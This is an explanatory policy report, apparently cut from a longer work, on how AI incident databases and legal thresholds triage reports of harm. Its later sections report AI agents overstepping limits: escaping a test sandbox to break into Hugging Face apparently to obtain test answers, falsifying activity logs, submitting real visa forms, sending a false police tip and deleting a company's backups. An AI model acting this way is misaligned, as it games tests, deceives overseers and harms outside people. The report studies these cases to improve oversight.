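Here *p* is the chance that the user will carry out an attack, *s* is the chance that the police would prevent it, *H* is the harm the attack would do, and *C* is the harm a needless referral does to an innocent person. If the police would stop one attack in four, and the attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, a referral is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.4%. At that threshold, the police would investigate about 250 harmless people for every attacker. If a needless referral typically led to a lost job or weeks in custody, *C* might be ten times as high, and the threshold would rise to about 4%.

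Both thresholds are well below what most people would call a credible and imminent plan. People who think OpenAI should have called the police about the Tumbler Ridge account can therefore argue that the severity of a school shooting justifies acting on weaker evidence. People who worry about privacy can reply that the formula leaves out everyone who would stop confiding in the chatbot, and that police visits can turn violent, particularly when the person is mentally ill.

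Mistaken referrals to the police are also likely to fall heavily on the small group that the ratings missed, because someone in a psychotic episode may write alarming things with no intention of hurting anyone. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but an appeal can't undo a police visit, and someone the police have just visited is unlikely to publicise it.

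## Public databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms that involve AI. It gives one entry each to OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting (incident 1375) and to a Tencent chatbot that reportedly insulted a user who wanted help with code (incident 1382).

People outside AI companies depend on public incident databases because companies publish little of what their own users report. The best-known databases draw mostly on the news. They include an event if a journalist writes about it and an editor or software finds the article, so press attention plays much the same role as votes on a bug tracker.

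### How an event gets in

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. The editors record publicly documented allegations and do not rule on whether every claim is true, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). All reports about one event share one number, so a much-discussed event does not outweigh the others, as it could in a vote. But an event that nobody has reported publicly has no entry, however severe it was.

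The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have) and unrelated events. The page gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of events kept each day. By September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

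In the OECD's system, popularity affects an event's label and severity rating as well as whether it enters. If the articles about an event point to different labels, the event takes the most common one. Another language model rates severity from three articles, which the software chooses partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The model rates the event when it enters the monitor, and the software collects further articles for only about four days. If someone injured in a crash dies two weeks later, the entry may keep a severity rating from before the death.

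MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker gathers no cases of its own, so it lacks any event that the database is missing.

### What the news leaves out

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD's monitor for American incidents that affected workers and found 600, covered in 6,744 articles. The incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where 70% concerned future threats. Some events, such as the Hollywood strikes, drew heavy coverage "without regard to the actual exposure to AI-related harms" in the industry. Actors and writers make news more easily than warehouse staff, so a policymaker who counted entries could conclude that AI mainly threatens film-making.

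The language of news coverage also affects which incidents a database records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents that the AI Incident Database had missed. Of the 109 entries added between February and April 2026, at least ten concerned Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. Most were fake videos of doctors and celebrities selling medical products. One, from 2023, featured the footballer Luka Modrić. Local journalists or fact-checkers had already covered these cases. The database's count for the region rose because an editor searched there, much as publicity can raise the number of reports about a drug without any increase in harm.

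### Checking the news against California's collision reports

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the AI Incident Database tracks real events. The team included people who run the database and the MIT tracker. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and total mileage every year. Few other uses of AI have such mandatory records.

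Over the period compared, the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. Correlation ranges from −1, when two series always move in opposite directions, through 0, when they have no consistent relationship, to 1, when they move in step. Its square is the share of the variation in one series that the other can account for, about 1.5% here. Shifting the database's news-based series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

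The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to phases in which the harm is endemic (a constant presence) or rare because safeguards work. They did this separately for the news reports and the collision records. The two matched in 15.3% of months, but unrelated series with the same mix of phases would have matched in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

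Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision every month. In the remaining months, the two series agreed about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance.

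The two sources don't cover quite the same events. The database covers incidents outside California and includes Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the software. California's figures count collisions, many of them probably minor. The low correlation is a good reason not to use news counts to estimate how often self-driving cars crash, but it doesn't show that journalists missed the worst crashes. News counts rose sharply after fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. For fatal crashes on public roads, press attention might be a better guide to severity than the number of collisions, because police attend these crashes and passers-by photograph them, which seldom happens when a chatbot gives bad advice.

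News-based measures can also miss a fall in harm. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise stopped operating its cars, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based measure rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was too small to distinguish from chance, but someone relying on the database would have seen no sign that the collisions had nearly stopped.

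### Counts without a denominator

Even an accurate count of AI incidents can't show whether the technology is becoming more dangerous, because the count also depends on how much people use it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be using them more, or reporting may have improved.

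California's mileage records make it possible to calculate an incident rate for self-driving cars. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million miles there in autonomous mode, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was flat, while the rate fell by about 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, enough to roughly halve it over four years. However, the monthly figures varied so much that a trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274).

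The data are therefore compatible with either much safer cars or no improvement. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving explains the number of incidents, rather than rising danger. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, particularly because the incidents came from several places while the mileage data covered only California.

Most uses of AI have no equivalent of mileage records, and choosing what to count can also be difficult. Santoro considers hospitals the hardest case. Suppose AI contributes to harming 10 patients in a year when it is used in 10,000 visits, informs 50,000 decisions and produces 2 million outputs. The rate is 1 in 1,000 visits, 1 in 5,000 decisions or 1 in 200,000 outputs. Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an overall rate can hide much worse outcomes in one group, as the all-ages rate of myocarditis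 did.

For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues had to construct a denominator. They counted the stars on eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and gave older stars less weight. Stars measure popularity, and nobody knows how closely they track the number of deepfakes people make. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much.

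The researchers leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal. Even if it had, far more use at a constant rate of harm still means far more harm. Measuring harm relative to use helps to judge whether a tool is becoming more dangerous, but an organisation choosing which problem to tackle first also needs to know the total harm.

The OECD measures AI incidents as a share of all AI news. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but that their share has fallen. More stories about AI companies' profits would also lower that share, even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

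### Severity ratings from a language model

Severity ratings could put a rare, grave incident at the top of the list even if the press barely covered it. Rating 1,600 incidents by hand is slow, so the MIT tracker uses a language model. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises the reports about an incident and identifies the harms. It then rates their severity in a separate request that includes only structured information about those harms. Mylius left out commentary from the articles because it had contributed to mistakes, so dramatic writing should have less influence on the ratings.

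The model rates ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Most ratings are low. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) found that 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 were rated 5. An incident with a low financial rating can still be severe in other ways, such as by ruining someone's health.

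Combining ten ratings into one ranking can hide severe harm. An incident with a 5 for physical harm and a 1 for everything else averages 1.4, while an incident with a 2 for everything averages 2. The MIT AI Risk Initiative avoids this problem by letting users sort incidents by their highest rating instead. However, this method treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm, and Mylius does not claim that the levels are equivalent across types of harm.

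Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated ten incidents separately and then settled on joint answers. The team compared these with the ratings of eight language models, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On severity, the reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31, which is conventionally called "fair". Several models agreed with the joint answers at least that well.

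The pilot is weaker support than it seems, because the two reviewers often disagreed and so set a low standard for the models to match. The models also had an easier target than the reviewers did, since they were compared with the reviewers' joint answer, which removes some of each person's errors. The team chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, not different degrees of harm, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise a rare catastrophic case. MIT plans a larger study.

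### When severity weighting changed little

Abraham and colleagues also tried weighting the self-driving incidents by severity. They used an existing rating for each incident and gave the higher levels much larger weights:

| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Because 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, weighting had little effect. The weighted series rose somewhat faster than the plain count, but neither trend was statistically significant at the 5% level.

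Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were a poor measure of physical harm. The ratings came from a field about impact on national security, in which neither the Tesla death in 2016 nor the Uber death in 2018 counted as severe. If both had, those two crashes would have carried 100 of about 275 points for all 75 incidents. The result is therefore not evidence that severity makes no difference. Abraham and colleagues recommend an established scale, such as the one for road crashes that runs from property damage to death.

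### What a single entry can establish

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of the AI Incident Database as making similar incidents less likely to recur. The people who run the database did not set it up to measure how often harms occur. They modelled it partly on the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability one identifier, however many times attackers use it. The editors similarly proposed recording a repeat of a known incident, with the same system, causes and kind of harm, as a "variant". By this reasoning, one entry is enough to establish that a harm can happen.

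Incident databases can help prevent failures even when they don't show how common those failures are. In one 2026 entry, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted a company's database and its backups. Other companies can respond by keeping backups out of their agents' reach, even if they don't know how often such deletions happen.

A public incident database is less helpful for triage, because a regulator who can investigate only 20 of 1,600 entries has to choose among them, and entries represent very different amounts of harm. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, and many children went into foster care. The scandal counts as one entry, the same as a chatbot insulting a user.

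Readers also draw conclusions about frequency, even if the editors did not intend them to. In early 2026 the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason to be more careful in public statements about trends.

### Asking experts to judge the phase

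They propose that panels of experts use incident data and their own knowledge of the industry to declare which phase a type of harm has reached. Public health bodies made similar judgements during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were incomplete but governments still had to act.

To show how this might work, the researchers tried to find turning points in self-driving risk from the database's entries and general knowledge, without using the collision records. They excluded Teslas and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that risk would mainly follow miles driven. They picked the first incident involving a Waymo car in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. By their account, they identified two of the most important shifts in the statistics this way.

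This does not yet test an expert panel, because the same team had analysed the collision records and no independent experts took part. The assumption that cars don't become less safe would also hide a faulty software update. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reasoning found changes in how widely companies used the cars, not in how dangerous each car was.

Using phases for triage could also bring back the weakness of ranking by volume. Abraham and colleagues suggest that harms with few or no known cases may need only passive monitoring, while those that are expanding rapidly, or are endemic and uncontrolled, should get investigators immediately. They argue that serious incidents may follow milder ones, so acting on fast-growing harms could prevent a catastrophe. They also allow fixed safety rules for critical infrastructure and vulnerable people. But a harm that kills a few people every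 year without spreading would remain under passive monitoring unless one of those rules covered it. Public health bodies sometimes act before a disease spreads. A single confirmed case of smallpox, for example, would be an international emergency.

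## Legal thresholds for reporting serious AI incidents

Several governments now require AI developers to report certain incidents after a single case, much as countries must report smallpox. The duty to report depends on the kind of harm and sometimes its size, regardless of the number of complaints or the amount of press coverage. This avoids the main weakness of popularity-weighted triage, but severity thresholds can also miss serious problems. In 2026, for example, AI agents repeatedly broke into outside systems without clearly crossing a severity threshold.

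### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act covers incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California.

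| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | In force, but covers few systems so far |
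| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a model that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
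| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Start at the beginning of 2027 |

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the state later amended the act to match California.

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. In July the EU postponed most of the rules on these systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their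 own safety laws. The amended text on EUR-Lex also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after those dates. As a result, few companies are likely to report under Article 73 for at least another year.

The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must send reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these developers. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and names four areas of particular concern: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

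In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack requires the office to provide a form, for developers and the public, that covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it can leave a report from someone harmed by a model unreviewed.

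### A test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they should. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance, and applied them in order:

1. **Causation:** did AI contribute to the incident, and how certain is that?
2. **Scope:** do existing laws exclude the field, as many exclude military uses?
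3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights (the numbers that make it work) leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. **Harm:** has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
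6. **Spread:** does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility:** has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss:** did an event that could have caused harm, but did not, reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

Each incident ended up in one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

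| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
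| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | A pattern of lasting harm across borders |
| A network of over 280 websites planted Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern of lasting harm across borders |
| An exposed database on a platform for AI agents revealed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Little actual harm, but a serious near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Not severe enough to escalate, but a sign of wider risk |
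| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military uses are out of scope |
| OpenAI did not warn police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause it |

The criteria worked best for a single severe event clearly linked to AI. The discarded cases need careful reading, because an incident that requires no international response may still require a national one, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting did.

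The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the framework's criteria. Help with a biological or chemical weapon is grounds for immediate escalation, but the causation test comes first, so a case can be excluded for an unconfirmed causal link before anyone considers whether it involved such help. European drug regulators, by contrast, review even a single report of a designated medical event because the cause is still unknown.

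Another weakness of the test is its small sample of ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. For example, an agent's attack on a programmer on its own initiative might count as a loss of control, which would have moved the incident from "alert" to "escalate". The severity ratings are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper, the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test once the assessors grouped the cases, but neither reached level 4 in any single category against the scale's own descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine those scores. The assessors seem to have relied more on their own judgement that the harm was severe than on the scale.

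Gomez and colleagues' most useful result is their explanation of why existing laws miss cases. They identify four patterns and borrow a remedy from another field for most of them.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

Most of the reporting duties begin only after harm has occurred. California's rule on the theft of frontier model weights requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The developer can see the theft but probably not what the thief does with the model. By the time anyone connects the theft to the harm, a warning may be useless.

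Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They model this on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza, that countries must report even if there is only one case. The third criterion in their framework is a similar list of cases that must always be escalated. They find only one comparable trigger in current law, California's rule on models that deceive their developers.

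It is easier to list reportable diseases than reportable AI incidents. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but "loss of control" could describe anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to one that copies itself to another company's servers. If the definition is too broad, companies will report trivial failures, and if it is too narrow, they can decide that no incident has met it.

### Judging incidents one at a time

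SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining related ones. The AI Act acknowledges that harm can spread at scale but, according to Gomez and colleagues, has no working method for detecting patterns. These gaps matter for cumulative harm, in which many small harms add up to a serious one. At the peak of the Grok scandal, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the assessors rated their combined harm at 4 or 5.

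The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance, requires firms to group incidents that share a root cause. One of its thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. Suppose one software fault locks clients out of their accounts four times, affecting a different 30,000 each time. Each failure falls below the threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients and exceed it.

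Grouping failures by cause restores some of the value of counting, because repeated failures show that nobody has fixed the cause. A severity threshold alone excludes each minor failure, however often it recurs. But grouping depends on identifying causes correctly, which was also a problem for Microsoft's crash reports. A cause as broad as "the model made a mistake" would put every error into one incident, while treating each version of a model separately would split a fault that persists through ten updates into ten minor ones.

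Grouping related incidents also requires someone who can see all of them. A regulator cannot group incidents that companies never had to report, and one company cannot see a pattern that spans several. Even shared data might not be enough. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the AI companies' combined records would not have revealed the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered.

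### Thresholds that are hard to apply

Some legal tests are too vague for a developer to apply. A company that wants to know whether its model has infringed fundamental rights must first identify every relevant EU law, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the undefined terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify them.

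California's definition of a catastrophic risk has the opposite problem. Its limits are precise but extremely high: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to some of 10,000 users and falls far below both limits. A loss of control that injures one person is also reportable, so the gap is narrower than this example suggests. But the limit of 50 makes a rule based on severity depend on the number of victims as well. A failure that killed 40 people in a small community would not meet it, even if it killed everyone exposed.

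DORA's thresholds include more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 10% of users affected, a duration of over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. The percentage threshold protects customers of firms too small to have 100,000 clients. A similar rule for AI could use the affected share of a language group or of patients with a particular condition, if the developer knew which users belonged to those groups.

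Gomez and colleagues also want severity ratings to account for who is affected. A chatbot that agrees with a strange belief may do little harm to most people but a great deal to someone with psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but this information does not affect severity ratings.

### Harm with no clear beginning

Reporting laws are written for incidents that happen at a particular time, but some harms are ongoing, such as the psychological harm that chatbots may do to a small share of their users every week. If a company must report such harm for as long as it exists, it will be reporting permanently and regulators will soon learn nothing from the reports, but if it doesn't have to report the harm, regulators never hear about it.

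Financial firms face a similar problem with fraud. They expect some every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a tolerance limit. For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Developers would first have to agree on categories and measure them continuously before setting limits. OpenAI counts users with signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic measures conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or actions, so their figures aren't comparable.

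Such limits would work better for companies with many users. Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's users show signs of psychosis or mania in an ordinary week, and the company must report a 5% rise. With 100 million users, the usual number is 70,000 and chance alone would typically move it by about 260, so an increase of 3,500 would be easy to detect. With 100,000 users, the usual number is 70 and chance would typically move it by about 8, which would hide an increase of 3 or 4. Small companies would therefore have to pool their data.

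Such limits have two drawbacks. A limit on the overall rate could miss a large rise in a small group, much as the all-ages rate of myocarditis hid the risk to young men. A limit based on the usual level also treats that level as acceptable, however bad it is. The Bank of England avoids the second problem by requiring firms to decide how much disruption would be intolerable, whatever level they are used to. The same approach would require an AI company to say how much harm it would accept, which is probably harder than measuring that harm.

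Changes in measurement could also set off false alarms, as Meta's figures for violent content suggest. But a limit would draw attention to trends that no law now requires companies to report. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic's study of Claude found that potentially harmful conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. No one was hurt. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

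Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, the news site that published the article, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

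KQED gives two reasons why the law did not apply: nobody had died or suffered an injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations. The second reason is open to dispute, because SB 53's rule on deception excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Pho reports that the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive their developer. It is harder to determine whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the law leaves the company to judge first.

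OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office found the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach, which did not obviously cause any of the four harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

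In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Because of the word "could", the definition would include failed attempts. But it closely fits the incident OpenAI had just had, and it would miss an agent that did harm without breaking into anything.

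### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic disclosed incidents of that kind in October 2026. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In July another model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

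One incomplete visa application is a nuisance, but twenty over several months are evidence that the models could reach live websites during tests, would use them when a practice site failed, and could keep doing so without anyone stopping them. The false tip shows that similar behaviour can affect people outside the company, because the police might have acted on it. Grouping these trivial events by cause would therefore give a reason to investigate early.

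A report of an unsanctioned AI action that did no serious harm would not show that a disaster was coming. Most such actions may never lead to serious harm, and a collection of reports would help establish that. If one unsanctioned action in 100 did serious harm, a law that required reports only after serious harm would miss 99 warnings, on average, before the first report. If the true figure were one in a million, investigating each warning would waste a great deal of effort. Without a record of the harmless cases, regulators can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

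A shorter deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much, because Anthropic sent the tip in July but did not discover it until late September. It told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company can meet it and still report months after the event. Fischer and Presta also describe delays after discovery. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

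### Should companies report near misses?

In September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main argument is that developers are often the only people who can see a danger before it causes harm, and they have the least reason to reveal it. KQED notes that nobody in government knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

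US federal agencies have moved in this direction, but only with voluntary guidance. In October they defined a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They defined a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa applications would probably count as control incidents, and the Hugging Face breach almost certainly would.

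Reporting in other industries offers some encouragement. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical fields, including aviation and nuclear power. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, a much higher share than for side effects of medicines. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting schemes for different groups of aviation workers. AI incidents may be harder to report than bird strikes, which are easy to recognise, because an engineer may not know whether an agent's odd behaviour was a near miss.

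Lower thresholds could overwhelm the people who read the reports, depending on what the rule covers. Sidhu and colleagues warn that monitoring systems already produce large numbers of alerts that staff must check. If ten large developers each reported one near miss a day, a regulator would receive 3,650 reports a year, fewer than European drug regulators receive in a day. If companies had to report every conversation in which a chatbot might have harmed someone, the number could reach millions. A lower threshold is therefore practical for agents that break out of their controls, while tolerance limits are better suited to widespread harm to users.

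Legal caution may be harder to overcome. A useful report explains what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards were inadequate, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Confidentiality rules help only partly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it lets the Attorney General, who is investigating the Hugging Face breach, pass them to other authorities. In the EU, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but others may still be able to use the report's contents.

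Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely work well for both learning from failures and punishing them, because fear of fines deters reporting. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. GovAI proposes trials of "safe harbour" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reporting less burdensome and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

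Safe harbour could also let a company that promptly reports a near miss escape punishment for carelessness that nearly killed someone, and could make suing harder for people harmed by a later failure. A reasonable compromise is to protect companies when they report a near miss, but not when they fail to fix the cause and harm follows.

Lower thresholds would also give officials more reports to rank. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but SB 53 does not specify which reports the office should examine first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices the state still has to make.

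## What the cases share, and a triage rule that counts severity

California's emergency office now faces a choice that software companies, drug regulators and social media platforms have already made in different ways. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | Who reports | What is counted | Where severity enters | How one report can rise | How the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | Users' computers, users, testers | Crashes, votes, duplicates | Engineers' ratings | A specialist recognises what it means | Engineers overlook a rare fault or mistake it for a harmless one |
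| Drug side effects | Doctors, patients, companies | Each drug–event pair, compared with other drugs | Lists of serious events | The event is on the designated list | Most cases go unreported, and publicity distorts the ratio |
| Vaccine myocarditis | Doctors, vaccinated people | Cases per million doses | The choice of conditions to monitor | It can't, because the tests need dozens of reports | The overall rate hides a small group |
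| Security flaws | Paid researchers, often with AI tools | Each flaw once | Reviewers' ratings, which set the reward | Reviewers read each report | Exaggerated reports use up reviewers' time, and many AI problems are out of scope |
| Social media posts | Users, trusted flaggers, software | Flags, predicted views | The order of the queue | Its category has priority, or a trusted flagger sent it | Reviewers misjudge the post, or organised groups send false flags |
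| ChatGPT | Users, software that scans chats | Ratings, accounts with warning signs | Criteria for bans and police referrals | Software flags the account and staff read it | Users in danger give good ratings, or the criteria are too strict |
| Incident databases | Journalists, the public | Events in the news | A language model's ratings, after entry | An editor accepts it | Events without publicity never enter |
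| Legal thresholds | AI developers | Victims or damage, for some thresholds | The definition of a reportable incident | It meets the definition | Near misses and patterns of small harms fall below the threshold |

When a single report of a severe failure led to action, somebody had usually decided beforehand what such a report would look like. John Lambert knew how a failed attack crashes a program, European drug regulators had their list of about 60 events, and OpenAI had offered a reward for a universal jailbreak.

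Better ranking would not have prevented every failure. Facebook's reviewers had read the post about the human rights defender in Myanmar, OpenAI's staff had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages, and Microsoft's engineers had apparently seen the testers' warnings about deleted files. All three companies misjudged the reports or set the bar for action too high.

### Pay, exposure and harm that victims don't notice

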